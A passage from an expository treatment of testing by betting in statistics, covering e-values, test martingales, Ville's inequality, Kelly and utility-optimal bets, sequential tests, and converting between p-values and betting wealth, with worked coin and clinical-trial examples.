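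We can measure the cost of learning by comparing the mixture with the best fixed bet in hindsight. After 70 heads in 100 tosses, the best fixed bet has 8.8 times as much money as the mixture. For large n the factor is about √(n/(2πθ(1 − θ))), where θ is the observed frequency of heads, so after 10,000 tosses with 70% heads it is about 87. The best bet's wealth by then is about e⁸²³, and dividing it by 87 reduces the exponent by less than 5. The reduction in the exponent per toss goes to zero, so in the long run the mixture grows as fast as the bet of someone who knew the true probability. Ramdas and Wang state that mixtures and plug-in bets both have this property under rather weak assumptions, provided the mixture puts some weight near every alternative.

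In the short run, however, learning can cancel all the growth. At 60% heads, the best growth rate is 0.020 per toss, but learning reduces growth by 0.021 per toss over the first 100 tosses, so the mixture finishes at 0.91.

In the same discussion, Dawid raised the possibility that Skeptic could avoid the cost by placing a whole family of bets and reporting the best result, and wondered whether the maximum would need some adjustment. It does for the coin. A payoff equal to that of the best fixed bet in hindsight has an expected value of about 13.2 under a fair coin, so a Skeptic with one unit can afford only 1/13.2 of it. This gives him about 284 after 70 heads and 0.57 after 60.

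Coding theorists call this construction normalised maximum likelihood. Its advantage is that it loses the same factor of 13.2 relative to the best fixed bet on every sequence, whereas the uniform mixture can lose a factor of 101. But Skeptic has to decide on 100 tosses in advance. If he recalculates the score after each toss, dividing by the right constant for that number of tosses, the scores are no longer the wealth of any betting strategy. After a head and a tail the score is 0.400, and after the third toss it is about 0.410 whichever way the coin falls, a guaranteed profit that no bet at fair prices can provide. Polson and colleagues trace the problem to the constant, which depends on the full sample size, and show that codes built up one prediction at a time, as with Laplace's rule, avoid it.

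### The implied target

Before running a study, a scientist would like to know how much money her bet could be expected to make. Shafer proposes the implied target,

exp(Σ q(y) log(q(y)/p(y))),

where Q is the alternative implied by the bet. It is the Kelly growth rate turned back into money. For 100 tosses and a bet on 0.7, the target is 3,745, which is also what the bet pays after exactly 70 heads. The expected payoff under Q is far larger, about 2.8 million, because a few very lucky sequences dominate it. The target is a better guide to a typical result.

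Shafer compares the target with power and the p-value in examples where the outcome y is normal with standard deviation 10 and the forecast mean is 0.

| Alternative mean | Outcome y | One-sided p-value | Power of the 5% test | Implied target | Payoff of q/p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 0.00135 | 6% | 1.005 | 1.34 |
| 37 | 16.5 | 0.0495 | 98% | 939 | 0.48 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.31 | 64% | 7.39 | 0.37 |

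In the first row, the alternative is so close to the null that no outcome of ordinary size could have distinguished them, as the target of 1.005 showed in advance. The p-value suggests a discovery because the observed 30 is three standard deviations from the forecast, but 30 is almost as far from the alternative. Such an outcome counts against both hypotheses, and a Skeptic who had bet on a mean of 20 or 30 would have made a lot of money.

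In the second row, the target of 939 suggested that the study would be decisive, but the bet lost half its money. Shafer first says that this result favours the null too weakly to merit attention, and later that it "strongly suggests" the alternative is no better. The weaker claim is right, because the likelihood ratio favours the null by only about two to one.

Shafer's best argument for the target is that a scientist can't avoid it. She can decline to calculate power by refusing to name an alternative, but her bet and the null determine the target. He wants editors to require it, and suggests that a study with a high target and a plausible implied alternative may deserve publication even if the bet loses. The alternative needs to be plausible because an all-or-nothing bet at the 5% level always has a target of 20, however unreasonable its implied alternative.

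Christian Hennig objects in the discussion that Shafer's alternatives are unrealistically precise. A test that rejects for large values of y is directed against every distribution that makes large values more probable, and Hennig sees no reason to commit to one of them when interpreting the result. He worries that readers will take a successful bet as support for the alternative it implies. Skeptic can meet part of this objection by betting on a mixture, which spreads his money over many alternatives, but he still has to decide how to spread it.

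### The case against a single criterion

A theorem of Ramdas and Wang supports the logarithm. They consider any numerical score for bets under Q and impose two axioms. The first is that if Skeptic prefers one bet to another, he still prefers it when both payoffs are multiplied by the same constant, as happens when he arrives with money from an earlier experiment. The second is that if endlessly repeating the less preferred bet is certain in the limit to carry his wealth past any threshold, endlessly repeating the preferred one must be too. For payoffs bounded above and away from zero, only the expected logarithm and increasing functions of it satisfy both axioms.

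The argument depends mostly on the second axiom, which someone who will test a hypothesis only once has no reason to accept. Ramdas and Wang themselves construct an admittedly artificial bet that multiplies Skeptic's money by more than 148 with probability 99% under Q but has an expected logarithm of minus infinity. It is an excellent bet for a single test, but the remaining 1% includes losses so severe that endless reinvestment would ruin him.

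Koning (2024), in *How e-values generalize hypothesis testing*, replaces the logarithm with any utility function U that describes how much a given amount of evidence is worth to the tester. Skeptic then maximises the expected value of U(E) under Q. To raise his payoff on outcome y by a small amount, he pays in proportion to p(y) and gains utility in proportion to q(y)U′(E(y)), where U′ is the slope of U. At the optimum, the gain per unit of money must be the same for every outcome, so for a smooth, concave U

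U′(E(y)) = λ p(y)/q(y),

with the constant λ set so that the bet costs 1. If U is the logarithm, U′(E) is 1/E and the solution is q/p. If U is the square root, the payoff is proportional to (q/p)², and a Skeptic who believes in 70% heads bets on about 84%. If U rises in a straight line to 1/α and then stays flat, extra evidence beyond 1/α is worth nothing, and the solution is the Neyman–Pearson test at level α.

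In all three cases, the payoff never decreases as the likelihood ratio increases. *Anytime Validity is Free* (2025) describes this as a general feature of utility-optimal bets. The choice of utility therefore determines how steeply the payoff rises with the likelihood ratio, but does not change the ranking of the outcomes.

The choice of bet matters, for example, when Skeptic bets on 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. Suppose a journal will publish only if Skeptic's wealth reaches 20. The growth-optimal bet reaches 20 if there are at least 63 heads, which happens with probability of about 31%. The all-or-nothing bet on at least 59 heads succeeds with probability of about 62%, but it still pays only 22.6 after 70 heads, when the growth-optimal bet pays 432. If reaching 20 is the only goal and nobody will collect more data, the all-or-nothing bet is clearly better.

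Koning draws the same conclusion. He regards the logarithm as an elegant default for long-run data collection but objects to its reputation as a universal answer. A poor choice of utility reduces the evidence a tester gathers but never makes it invalid. He also works with utilities that follow a power of the payoff up to a cap. *Bentkus-type asymptotic e-values* (2026) likewise looks for payoffs between the two extremes, because all-or-nothing bets are fragile. A bet that pays either 20 or nothing can never reject if the required level later turns out to be 4.9% instead of 5%.

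A tester may also care about time. A likelihood ratio that reaches 20 after ten years may be of no use to a drug company. In *Time-sensitive anytime-valid testing*, Clerico, Wegel and colleagues (2026) let the tester attach a reward to the round in which Skeptic's wealth first reaches 1/α, with later rounds never worth more than earlier ones. Skeptic then maximises the expected reward under Q. They prove that he needs only his current wealth and the round number to choose each bet. They also prove that, when the null and the alternative are both single distributions, betting round by round does as well as using e-processes, a wider class of valid evidence measures that need not arise as anyone's wealth.

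A hard deadline, where rejection is worth 1 up to round T and 0 afterwards, leads back to the Neyman–Pearson test for T observations. If the reward instead decays gradually, as e^(−t/T) for rejection in round t, a simple approximate rule is to make the same bet in every round, with a payoff proportional to the likelihood ratio raised to a power greater than 1. As T grows, the power falls towards 1 and the rule approaches Kelly's. For the 70% coin, the power is 2, as with the square-root utility, when T is about 13.5 tosses.

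The rule doesn't account for the threshold 1/α, above which any extra money is wasted. Clerico and colleagues therefore also try a version that caps the payoff at the threshold and moves the surplus to other outcomes. In their numerical example, where the forecast is for a fair coin but the actual probability of heads is 2/3, this version is almost indistinguishable from the exact optimum.

An impatient Skeptic bets more boldly than a Kelly bettor, and sometimes too boldly. For example, if the data are normal with standard deviation 1, the forecast mean is 0 and the true mean is 0.25, the rule bets on a mean of 0.25 + 8/T. When T is 32, this is 0.5, twice the true mean, and the growth rate is zero. For smaller values of T, Skeptic's wealth tends to shrink, and he is relying on an early lucky run. With T = 20 he bets on 0.65, and his chance of ever reaching a wealth of 20 is at most about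 50%, whereas the Kelly bettor is certain to reach it eventually.

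## Reinvesting round by round: test martingales and Ville's inequality

A Kelly bettor who knows the true distribution can make the same bet in every round. Skeptic usually knows less, but he can use everything that has happened so far to choose his next bet, and he can quit whenever he likes. If the forecasts are correct, his expected wealth still never exceeds his starting wealth of 1, and his chance of ever multiplying his money by 20 is at most 1 in 20.

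### Wealth as a product of bets

Suppose Skeptic has Kₙ₋₁ after n − 1 rounds. Forecaster announces a distribution pₙ for the next outcome, and Skeptic puts all his money on a nonnegative payoff Eₙ that costs 1 under pₙ. (If he wants to hold half his money back, he chooses a payoff that returns at least 0.5 on every outcome.) After n rounds he has

Kₙ = E₁(y₁) × E₂(y₂) × … × Eₙ(yₙ),

where the choice of each payoff may depend on all the earlier outcomes.

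If the outcomes follow Forecaster's distributions, Eₙ(yₙ) has expected value 1 given the past, so the expected value of Kₙ given the past is Kₙ₋₁. A nonnegative process that starts at 1 and has this property is a test martingale. If Skeptic sometimes overpays, the expected next value is at most the present one, and his wealth is a test supermartingale. For example, if he stakes all his money in every round and pays a dollar for each 90 cents of expected payoff, he loses a tenth of his money per round on average.

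Every test martingale is a product of this kind. Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues (2020), in *Admissible anytime-valid sequential inference must rely on nonnegative martingales*, recover the bets by dividing each value of the process by the previous one, counting 0/0 as 1.

Now let the null hypothesis be a single distribution P for the whole sequence, so that pₙ is the conditional probability of the next outcome under P. Each bet is a likelihood ratio qₙ(yₙ)/pₙ(yₙ), where qₙ is the alternative that Skeptic's bet implies in that round. The product of the denominators is the probability of the whole sequence under P. The product of the numerators is its probability under a distribution Q that we build up from the qₙ, one conditional probability at a time. Therefore

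Kₙ = q(y₁, …, yₙ) / p(y₁, …, yₙ).

Suppose Skeptic starts with 1 unit of capital and bets against a fair coin. On the first toss he bets as if the chance of heads were 70%. If he wins, he bets on the second toss as if it were 60%, and if he loses, he bets nothing. After two heads he has 1.4 × 1.2 = 1.68. This equals the probability of two heads under his implied alternative Q, which is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, divided by the fair coin's probability of 0.25. Skeptic's bets therefore imply a single alternative for the whole sequence, even though he changes them from round to round.

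### Stopping, and the first crossing

If P is true, a test martingale has expected value 1 after any fixed number of rounds. Skeptic may hope to do better by choosing when to stop. A stopping time τ is a rule for deciding, from the outcomes so far, whether to stop. He might stop when he has doubled his money or when his grant runs out.

To see that this doesn't help, let Skeptic follow his strategy until τ and then make no more bets. This is itself a permitted strategy, so his expected wealth after n rounds is still at most 1. Part of that expected wealth comes from games that have stopped by round n, and the rest comes from games still in progress. The second part can't be negative, because wealth can't be negative. We can therefore drop it and keep the inequality:

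E[K_τ; τ ≤ n] ≤ 1.

The left-hand side is the expected stopped wealth, counting only games that have stopped by round n. It grows with n but never exceeds 1, so the expected wealth at τ is at most 1, however long Skeptic waits. For games that never stop, K_τ is the limit of Skeptic's wealth, which exists with probability 1. The bound still holds when we include these games.

Ville's inequality follows from one particular choice of τ. Let Skeptic stop in the first round in which his wealth reaches 1/α. Whenever he stops, he has at least 1/α, so

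(1/α) × P(he ever stops) ≤ 1,

and the probability of ever reaching 1/α is at most α. Wang and Ramdas (2024), in *Testing by Betting while Borrowing and Bargaining*, prove it in much the same way. They stop at the first crossing or at a fixed round T, whichever comes first, apply Markov's inequality, and then let T grow.

The bound in Ville's inequality can be exact. A Skeptic who starts with 1 and stakes everything on heads in every toss of a fair coin reaches 16 if the first four tosses are heads, which has probability exactly 1/16. But his next win takes him from 16 to 32, so he reaches 20 only if the first five tosses are heads, which has probability 1/32. A test that rejects the fair coin when his capital reaches 20 therefore has a false-positive rate of about 3%, instead of the 5% that Ville's inequality allows.

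The inequality also applies from any later round. Whatever wealth Skeptic has then, the chance that he will ever multiply it by another 20 is at most 1 in 20. The inequality also covers a moment picked in hindsight, because it bounds the probability that the wealth was ever that high. The bound on expected wealth doesn't extend to such moments, so anyone who reports the running maximum as if it were current wealth has to correct it.

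### What peeking costs

An ordinary p-value offers no such protection. A two-sided 5% test of a normal mean rejects a true null hypothesis 5% of the time at any sample size that the tester fixes in advance. If she also tests halfway through, and rejects if either p-value is below 0.05, the error rate is about 8%. It rises to about 19% with ten equally spaced tests and about 37% with a hundred. If she keeps testing indefinitely as data arrive, she is certain to reject eventually. *Anytime-valid sequential testing for elicitable functionals via supermartingales* (2022) gives this inflation as the reason for using test supermartingales when nobody knows the final sample size.

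Protection against peeking usually costs precision. Ramdas and colleagues illustrate this with an interval for the mean of normal data with standard deviation 1. At any stopping time, their interval contains the true mean with probability at least 1 − α, and after n observations its half-width is

√[(1 + 1/n) log((n + 1)/α²) / n].

The formula comes from a Skeptic who spreads his money over possible means according to a standard normal density. The interval contains every mean against which his wealth is still below 1/α. For α = 0.05 and n = 100, the half-width is 0.327, against 0.196 for the usual 95% interval. At n = 10,000, the half-widths are 0.039 and 0.0196. The ratio therefore rises from about 1.7 to about 2, and it keeps rising, but only in proportion to the square root of log n.

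### Why Skeptic can't run up debts

The proof above dropped the games still in progress because their wealth couldn't be negative. That step can fail if wealth can go below zero. Suppose a gambler starts with 1, stakes 1 on heads at the first toss of a fair coin, doubles his stake after every loss and stops at the first head. He is certain to finish with 2, so his expected wealth at this stopping time is 2.

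Each of his bets is fair, so his expected wealth after any fixed number of tosses is still 1. After n tosses he has 2 with probability 1 − 2⁻ⁿ and 2 − 2ⁿ with probability 2⁻ⁿ. Games he has not yet won become rarer as n grows, but the debt in them grows just as fast, so they always lower his expected wealth by about 1. If he waits until he wins, no game is left unfinished and he ends with 2.

Wang and Ramdas ask what evidence remains if Skeptic may borrow without interest. His net wealth, which is what he holds minus what he owes, is still a martingale when the coin is fair. If he guarantees that it will never fall below some floor m, then

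(net wealth − m) / (1 − m)

is an e-value at any stopping time. Suppose the doubling gambler agrees to quit after ten tails. His floor is −1,022. If he wins, he has 2, and his evidence against the coin is 1,024/1,023, or about 1.001. The formula restores the no-bankruptcy rule by treating the whole amount at risk as his starting capital.

Wang and Ramdas also consider using gross wealth, without subtracting debts, as evidence. Skeptic then has to divide it by 1 plus his expected borrowing. They regard this as a serious drawback, because the discount depends on what he would have borrowed if the coin had fallen differently. They prove that in a single round borrowing can't raise the expected value of the evidence, properly rescaled, under any alternative. Borrowing might still help by some other standard. The expected logarithm can't be used, since net wealth can be negative.

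Bargaining raises a different problem. Suppose a casino pays 2.02 times the stake on either side of a fair coin. Skeptic can put half his money on heads and half on tails and gain 1% per toss without risk. After 302 tosses he has more than 20 times his original money and has learned nothing about the coin. Wang and Ramdas solve this by dividing his wealth by the riskless return and charging him interest at the same rate on anything he borrows.

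### Which evidence processes are admissible

An e-process needs only to have expected value at most 1 at every stopping time. Its values don't have to be anyone's wealth, so we might hope to find one that beats every betting strategy. Theorem 16 of Ramdas and colleagues rules this out for a point null: an e-process is admissible exactly when it is a nonnegative martingale starting at 1. (They allow an outside random number at the start, in which case the initial value only has to be 1 on average.)

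The argument for one direction is the same as for a single exact bet. A process that is never smaller than a test martingale and sometimes larger would have expected value above 1 in some round.

For the other direction, we start with an arbitrary e-process and find a martingale at least as large. Suppose a cautious statistician watches two tosses of a fair coin. She reports 1 at the start and 0.5 after the first toss, whatever the result. After the second toss, she reports 1.8 if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Her reports form an e-process, but no betting strategy at fair prices produces them.

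| | Start | After toss 1 | Toss 2 is heads | Toss 2 is tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her reports | 1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Snell envelope | 1 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Martingale | 1 | 1 | 1.9 | 0.1 |

The Snell envelope is the largest expected report she could get by stopping now or later. After the first toss she could stop with 0.5, but waiting gives an expected report of (1.8 + 0)/2 = 0.9. The envelope is never below the reports, because she can always stop immediately. It starts at no more than 1, because the reports are an e-process. It is also a supermartingale, because letting a round pass can only reduce her opportunities to stop.

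Doob's decomposition then expresses the envelope as a martingale minus the envelope's total expected loss so far. This expected loss is 0.1 between the start and the first toss and zero after that. Adding the 0.1 back gives the last row, which is a test martingale and is never smaller than the original reports, so the original was inadmissible. The same construction works for any e-process against a point null. If the resulting martingale starts below 1, the statistician can add the shortfall throughout.

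### Admissible tests and Wald's test

A sequential test at level α may reject at any time as data arrive, provided that its probability of ever rejecting a true null is at most α. By Ville's inequality, rejecting when a test martingale reaches 1/α gives such a test. Theorem 16 also shows that the admissible tests are those that use a martingale that never jumps past 1/α and whose final value is always either 0 or 1/α.

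The proof turns a test back into a bet. An admissible test must have an error probability of exactly α, since otherwise the tester could use an outside random number to reject slightly more often. Define

Mₙ = P(the test ever rejects, given the first n outcomes) / α.

This is the value, after n rounds, of 1/α tickets that each pay 1 if the test ever rejects. The tickets cost 1 in total at the start. Their value is a martingale under P because it is the expected value of a fixed payoff given a growing amount of data. It equals 1/α as soon as the test rejects, and it can't go higher because a probability can't exceed 1. If the test never rejects, the tickets end up worthless.

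An admissible e-process can therefore make a poor test. The process that always equals 1, for example, never rejects anything.

Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s, is closer to the ideal. The tester computes the running likelihood ratio of Q to P and rejects the null when the ratio reaches 1/α. The original test also has a lower threshold, at which the tester accepts the null. Ramdas and colleagues note that Wald proved the error bound from scratch, although he knew of Ville's thesis.

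Wald's test does overshoot. Suppose P is a fair coin, Q gives heads a probability of 70%, and the threshold is 20. Each head multiplies the ratio by 1.4, so the ratio is between 20 and 28 when it first crosses the threshold. In the games that never cross, the ratio shrinks toward zero, so the games that cross must account for its whole expected value of 1. The true error rate is therefore 1 divided by the average ratio at crossing, or between 3.6% and 5%.

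Skeptic can avoid some of this waste. With 16 in hand, the usual bet gives him 22.4 on heads and 9.6 on tails. A bet that pays 20 on heads and 12 on tails also costs 16, still lets him reject on heads, and leaves him with more on tails. Lasse Fischer and Aaditya Ramdas developed a general method for removing overshoot. The e-values in *Adaptive clinical trials based on design-optimal e-values with automatic curtailment* (2026), designed for trials with a finite horizon, also avoid overshoot.

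### Does betting lose power when the sample is capped?

Holmes and Walker (2026), in *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference*, argue that e-processes are a poor choice for the many experiments that have a maximum sample size N. In their main example, the data are normal with standard deviation 1, the null mean is 0, the true mean is 0.13 and N is 500. The ordinary one-sided test at the 5% level has power 0.90. The e-process they use for comparison has power 0.44, even with ten extra observations, and they say that such methods often need nearly twice the sample to match the ordinary test's power.

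They propose to ask, after each observation, how likely the ordinary test is to reject at observation N if the remaining data come from the null distribution. For normal data with sum Sₙ so far, this probability is

Qₙ = 1 − Φ((z√N − Sₙ)/√(N − n)),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and z is the critical value, 1.645 for a 5% test. The tester rejects early if Qₙ passes a threshold such as 0.95. With ten extra observations allowed, this method had power 0.91. When Holmes and Walker applied the same idea to the International Stroke Trial, which compared death rates with and without aspirin among 19,397 patients, the probability passed 0.95 after 7 of the 15 months.

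But Qₙ divided by its starting value is a test martingale. Holmes and Walker prove that Qₙ is a martingale in this example, and at the 5% level Qₙ/0.05 is the value of 20 tickets that each pay 1 if the ordinary test rejects at the end. If the average of the first 250 observations is 0.13, Qₙ is about 0.39 and Skeptic's wealth is about 7.9. He has made the all-or-nothing bet of a classical test, and his wealth is the current price of that bet, calculated much as Pascal priced an unfinished game. Holmes and Walker have therefore compared two bets, and the more powerful one is also an e-process.

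*Anytime Validity is Free* had already made this connection, and its figures help explain the gap. With 100 observations and a true mean of 0.3, the ordinary test has 91% power. Wald's rule has 79% if the tester knows the true mean and 47% if she has to estimate it as she goes, so most of the loss comes from not knowing the mean. The ordinary one-sided test avoids this loss because it is the same for every positive mean.

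Holmes and Walker's e-process has a particularly large disadvantage because it spreads Skeptic's money over means with a standard deviation of 1, although the true mean is 0.13, and puts half of it on negative means. A Skeptic who bet on exactly 0.13 would have power of about 79%. But the objection holds for the e-processes people normally use, which are designed for long-run growth rather than rejection by a deadline.

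Rejecting early loses some power even with the better bet. The 20 tickets can't be worth exactly 20 before observation N, since extreme later data could always reverse the result. In one simulated run in *Anytime Validity is Free*, the probability of rejection stayed above 0.999 after observation 77 of 100 but hadn't reached 1. To reject as soon as this probability reaches γ, the tester has to run the underlying test at level γα. With γ = 0.95, Holmes and Walker put the loss of power at about half a percentage point at most, and the average experiment in their example stops after 384 observations. With γ = 0.1, the average falls to 244, but power drops to 0.82.

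Their other complaint is that thresholds from the martingale inequality are inadmissible. With the underlying test at level 0.0475, the inequality gives a threshold of 0.95. Simulation shows that 0.88 is enough to keep the overall error at 5%, so the tester can reject sooner. The complaint is correct, and it is another case of overshoot. A probability of 0.95 corresponds to wealth of 20, but the wealth can jump past that to as much as 1/0.0475, or about 21.

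Simulation lets a tester find the threshold without thinking about a martingale, and Holmes and Walker conclude that testers can do without martingales. But for a point null, the improved test still has one, the value of 20 tickets on the event that the test ever rejects, and it reaches 20 exactly when the test rejects. The same applies to group sequential designs, which fix a few interim analyses in advance, so choosing a better schedule against a point null amounts to choosing a better bet. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) acknowledges that these designs can be more powerful than a single e-value threshold when the schedule is known.

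If Skeptic bets on the ordinary test, he has either 20 units or nothing at observation N, and with nothing he can't continue if more data become available. *Anytime Validity is Free* therefore does not recommend such bets to everyone. Skeptic has more options before N. If he abandons the experiment when Qₙ is 0.3, he can run a new one at the 30% level and keep an overall error rate of 5%. In betting terms, he carries over 6 units and needs to multiply them by 3⅓ to reach 20.

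The running likelihood ratio never forces Skeptic to stop, and *Anytime Validity is Free* relates it to the most powerful test of P against Q based on N independent observations, at level exp(−N × D(Q, P)), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Under regularity conditions, the value of Skeptic's tickets on that test approaches the running likelihood ratio as N grows. A Kelly bettor is therefore betting, in effect, on a very large experiment with a very strict threshold. For normal data with a true mean of 0.5, the level at N = 100 is already about 4 in a million.

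## What Skeptic's wealth says as evidence

Suppose Skeptic stops betting against a point null with a wealth of 20. The data are then 20 times as probable under the alternative that his bets imply as under the null. By Ville's inequality, he had at most a 5% chance of ever reaching that wealth if the null is true. Neither fact means that the null has a 5% chance of being true. If a scientist's prior odds were 1 to 100 for the implied alternative against the null, multiplying them by 20 raises them to only 1 to 5.

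### Grades of evidence

Shafer suggests that multiplying one's money by 5 might merit attention, and that multiplying it by 100 or 1,000 might be conclusive. Vovk (2023), in *Logic of subjective probability*, borrows a finer scale from Harold Jeffreys, who devised it for Bayes factors. A Bayes factor is the ratio of the probabilities that two hypotheses assign to the data. If a hypothesis contains several distributions, the analyst averages over them with prior weights.

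| Skeptic's wealth | Evidence against Forecaster | Chance of ever passing the lower limit under the null |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | None | |
| 1 to 3.16 | "Not worth more than a bare mention" | |
| 3.16 to 10 | Substantial | At most 32% |
| 10 to 31.6 | Strong | At most 10% |
| 31.6 to 100 | Very strong | At most 3.2% |
| Above 100 | Decisive | At most 1% |

On this scale, 5 is substantial, 20 is strong and 100 is on the border of decisive. The limits are powers of √10, so the money needed for each grade is √10 times that needed for the grade below. Even when the forecaster is correct, the chance of reaching substantial evidence could be as high as 32%, compared with 5% in a conventional test. But this bound has to cover every betting strategy, and for many of them the true chance is far lower.

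### Conversions to and from p-values

A p-value is a number that falls to α or below with probability at most α under the null, whatever α is. The reciprocal of an e-value E has this property because, by Markov's inequality,

P(1/E ≤ α) = P(E ≥ 1/α) ≤ α.

So a wealth of 20 gives a p-value of 0.05, and a wealth of 5 gives 0.2.

No rule that uses only the value of E can do better. Suppose a rule g turns every e-value into a valid p-value, and let e be any number that is at least 1. One possible bet pays e with probability 1/e and nothing otherwise, so the p-value is g(e) with probability at least 1/e. But a valid p-value is g(e) or less with probability at most g(e), so g(e) must be at least 1/e. If e is below 1, the same argument with a bet that always pays e shows that the p-value must be 1.

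A tester who is willing to use a random number can reject more often. At the 5% level, she rejects with probability E/20, or with certainty if E is at least 20, so a wealth of 5 gives her a one in four chance of rejecting. Under the null, she rejects with probability at most 1/20, because E has an expected value of at most 1. Chugg and colleagues mention Koning's proposal to use the rejection probability of such a test as a measure of evidence in its own right.

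Going from p-values to wealth is harder. If Skeptic had known the p-value in advance, he could have made an all-or-nothing bet at that level and multiplied his money by 1/p. Shafer calls it cheating to pretend that he did. Skeptic couldn't buy the payoff 1/p anyway, because its price, the integral of 1/u from 0 to 1, is infinite.

Skeptic has to shrink 1/p to a payoff he could have bought for one unit, and a calibrator does this. It is a decreasing, nonnegative function f whose integral from 0 to 1 is 1, which makes f(p) a fair bet. Shafer prefers 1/√p − 1, which he applied to Fisher's dice. Chugg and colleagues mention the family κp^(κ−1), with κ between 0 and 1, and the average of that family over κ. The table compares these calibrators with −log p.

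| p-value | 1/p (not a fair bet) | 1/√p − 1 | κp^(κ−1) with κ = ½ | Average over κ | −log p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20 | 3.5 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 9.0 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 4.6 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 30.6 | 15.8 | 20.8 | 6.9 |
| 0.000001 | 1,000,000 | 999 | 500 | 5,239 | 13.8 |

All the calibrators have the same integral, so none can be better than another everywhere. Shafer admits that the choice is arbitrary and says he likes his own because it is easy to remember. His calibrator also comes close to Jeffreys's rule of thumb, which equates a p-value of 0.05 with about 3.16 and one of 0.01 with 10.

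In the discussion of Shafer's paper, the epidemiologist Sander Greenland objects that some scores do have a natural justification. He prefers −log₂ p, which measures surprise in bits. Shafer replies that this is a good measure of information but not a bet, because its expected value under the null is about 1.44 rather than 1. Using the natural logarithm makes it a fair bet, but one that pays only 13.8 on a p-value of one in a million.

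Converting a p-value into wealth and back loses information. A p-value of 0.01 gives a wealth of 9 under Shafer's rule, and converting back gives a p-value of 1/9, or about 0.11. The tester needs to start with a p-value of about 0.0023 to get back 0.05. Neither conversion uses the details of the original test, so both must allow for the worst case. A statistician who wants an e-value should therefore design a bet for the problem rather than calibrate a p-value.

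### Winnings that Skeptic has lost again

A Skeptic who reaches 100 and then falls back to 2 would overstate the evidence against Forecaster by reporting the 100. Suppose he starts with 1 and stakes everything on heads in every toss of a fair coin. His expected wealth is always 1, but the expected value of his highest wealth over n tosses is 1 + n/2. After 38 tosses, his expected highest wealth is 20, although he has almost certainly lost everything.

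If M is Skeptic's highest wealth, 1/M is a valid p-value by Ville's inequality, even if he never stops betting. If he said in advance that he would reject when his wealth reached 20, he can reject at that point, and later losses don't affect the 5% bound on the probability of a false rejection.

If Skeptic's wealth reaches a maximum of M, 1/M is a p-value, so he can also shrink the maximum with a calibrator. Shafer's rule turns M into √M − 1, so a peak of 100 becomes 9. As Shafer notes, Dawid and others proved in 2011 that the functions acceptable for shrinking p-values are the same as those acceptable for adjusting maxima.

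Skeptic can obtain this amount as real winnings by insuring himself. He divides his starting unit among many accounts that all follow his strategy. Each account stops for good when it has multiplied its money by its own factor m. If he spreads the money over all factors above 1 with density ½m^(−3/2), the accounts that have stopped by the time the strategy peaks at M hold at least

∫₁ᴹ m × ½m^(−3/2) dm = √M − 1.

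The accounts still running add K/√M, where K is the current wealth of the original strategy. After a steady climb to 100 and a fall to 2, the insured Skeptic has about 9.2 and the uninsured one has 2. But the insurance is expensive. If the strategy is still at 100, the insured Skeptic has only 19. After a small peak, the insurance isn't worth having. In the three-round rain example, Skeptic peaked at 3.5 and finished with 2, while the adjusted maximum is only 0.87.

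Dawid asked Shafer about an experimenter who tosses a coin many times but reports only the tosses up to the point where heads were furthest ahead of tails. If the betting strategy was fixed in advance, the same adjustment, √K − 1, is still fair, because Skeptic's wealth K at the end of the reported tosses can't be more than his maximum over the whole sequence. The correction is severe, but a reader who doesn't know how many tosses the experimenter left out can't safely use a milder one.

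### Extending a promising trial

Chugg and colleagues describe a clinical trial in which data from 50 patients give a p-value of 0.1, though the researchers had hoped for 0.05. Their boss finds the result promising and pays for another 30 patients.

If they now pool all 80 patients and calculate an ordinary p-value, it will be wrong. Suppose they reject if the first p-value is below 0.05, and extend the trial if it is between 0.05 and 0.2. With a one-sided test on normal data, they reject a true null about 7% of the time. The test on the first 50 patients already rejects a true null 5% of the time, and any rejections after an extension add to that.

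The p-value can be invalid even if the extension never happens. In a second version of the story, the boss hears only that the result is promising and offers to pay for an extension. He then learns that the p-value is 0.1 and changes his mind. The trial has followed its original plan, but if the p-value had been 0.06, he might have gone ahead, and the researchers would have had a second chance of getting below 0.05. To calculate a valid p-value, they would have to know what the boss would have done with results that never occurred.

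With bets, the researchers multiply the wealth from the two groups. Shafer's calibrator turns the first p-value of 0.1 into a wealth of 2.16. If the next 30 patients on their own give a p-value of 0.01, the calibrator turns that into 9, and the product is about 19.5. Fisher's method for combining independent p-values gives 0.008, which looks far stronger than 1/19.5, or about 0.051. But Fisher's method is valid only if the second group was going to be tested whatever the first one showed. Much of the remaining gap comes from calibration, and the researchers would usually do better to design bets for both groups directly.

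Shafer argues that the betting principle permits such extensions and Cournot's principle does not. Suppose one team tests a theory with an experiment, and another team reads the result, thinks of an experiment that nobody had considered, and bets on it. At the start, nobody had a joint probability distribution for the two results, because nobody had a model of who would react to the first result or how. The product of the two payoffs is therefore not the payoff of any single bet, and nobody picked out an event of small probability in advance. To apply Cournot's principle, Shafer says, we would have to imagine a "demigod" who knew the probabilities of all the experiments that people might invent. Under the betting principle, it is enough that the scientific community has multiplied its money.

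This argument is right about the content of each principle, but the principles differ less in practice than it may seem. If each new bet is fair given everything that happened before it, the product has an expected value of at most 1 under any joint distribution that agrees with the theory, however people choose their experiments. A follower of Cournot only has to assume that such a distribution exists, without knowing what it is. Shafer's version avoids this assumption, which is an advantage when the forecaster is a weather service that keeps changing its program.

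Two e-values can be multiplied only if the second bet is fair given the first result. If two analysts bet on the same 50 patients and finish with 30 and 2, they can't multiply these and claim 60. The average, 16, is still an e-value no matter how the two results depend on each other. Chugg and colleagues report that weighted averages are the only admissible way to combine e-values when nothing is known about their dependence.

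Shafer uses the contrast to discuss a scientist who tests 20 slightly different chemicals at the 5% level and finds an effect only with the last one. If she bet a dollar on each test, she spent $20 and got back $20, so she has no evidence. With less extreme bets, she might have had a modest win each time. Twenty wins that each multiplied her money by 1.2 would multiply it by about 38 overall. This would be strong evidence that at least one of the chemicals works, though it wouldn't show which.

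### Error levels chosen after seeing the data

A researcher plans to test at the 5% level, gets a p-value of 0.008, and reports a rejection at the 1% level. This is common, and under the null the p-value still falls below 0.01 only 1% of the time. The problem is the average harm caused by her false claims.

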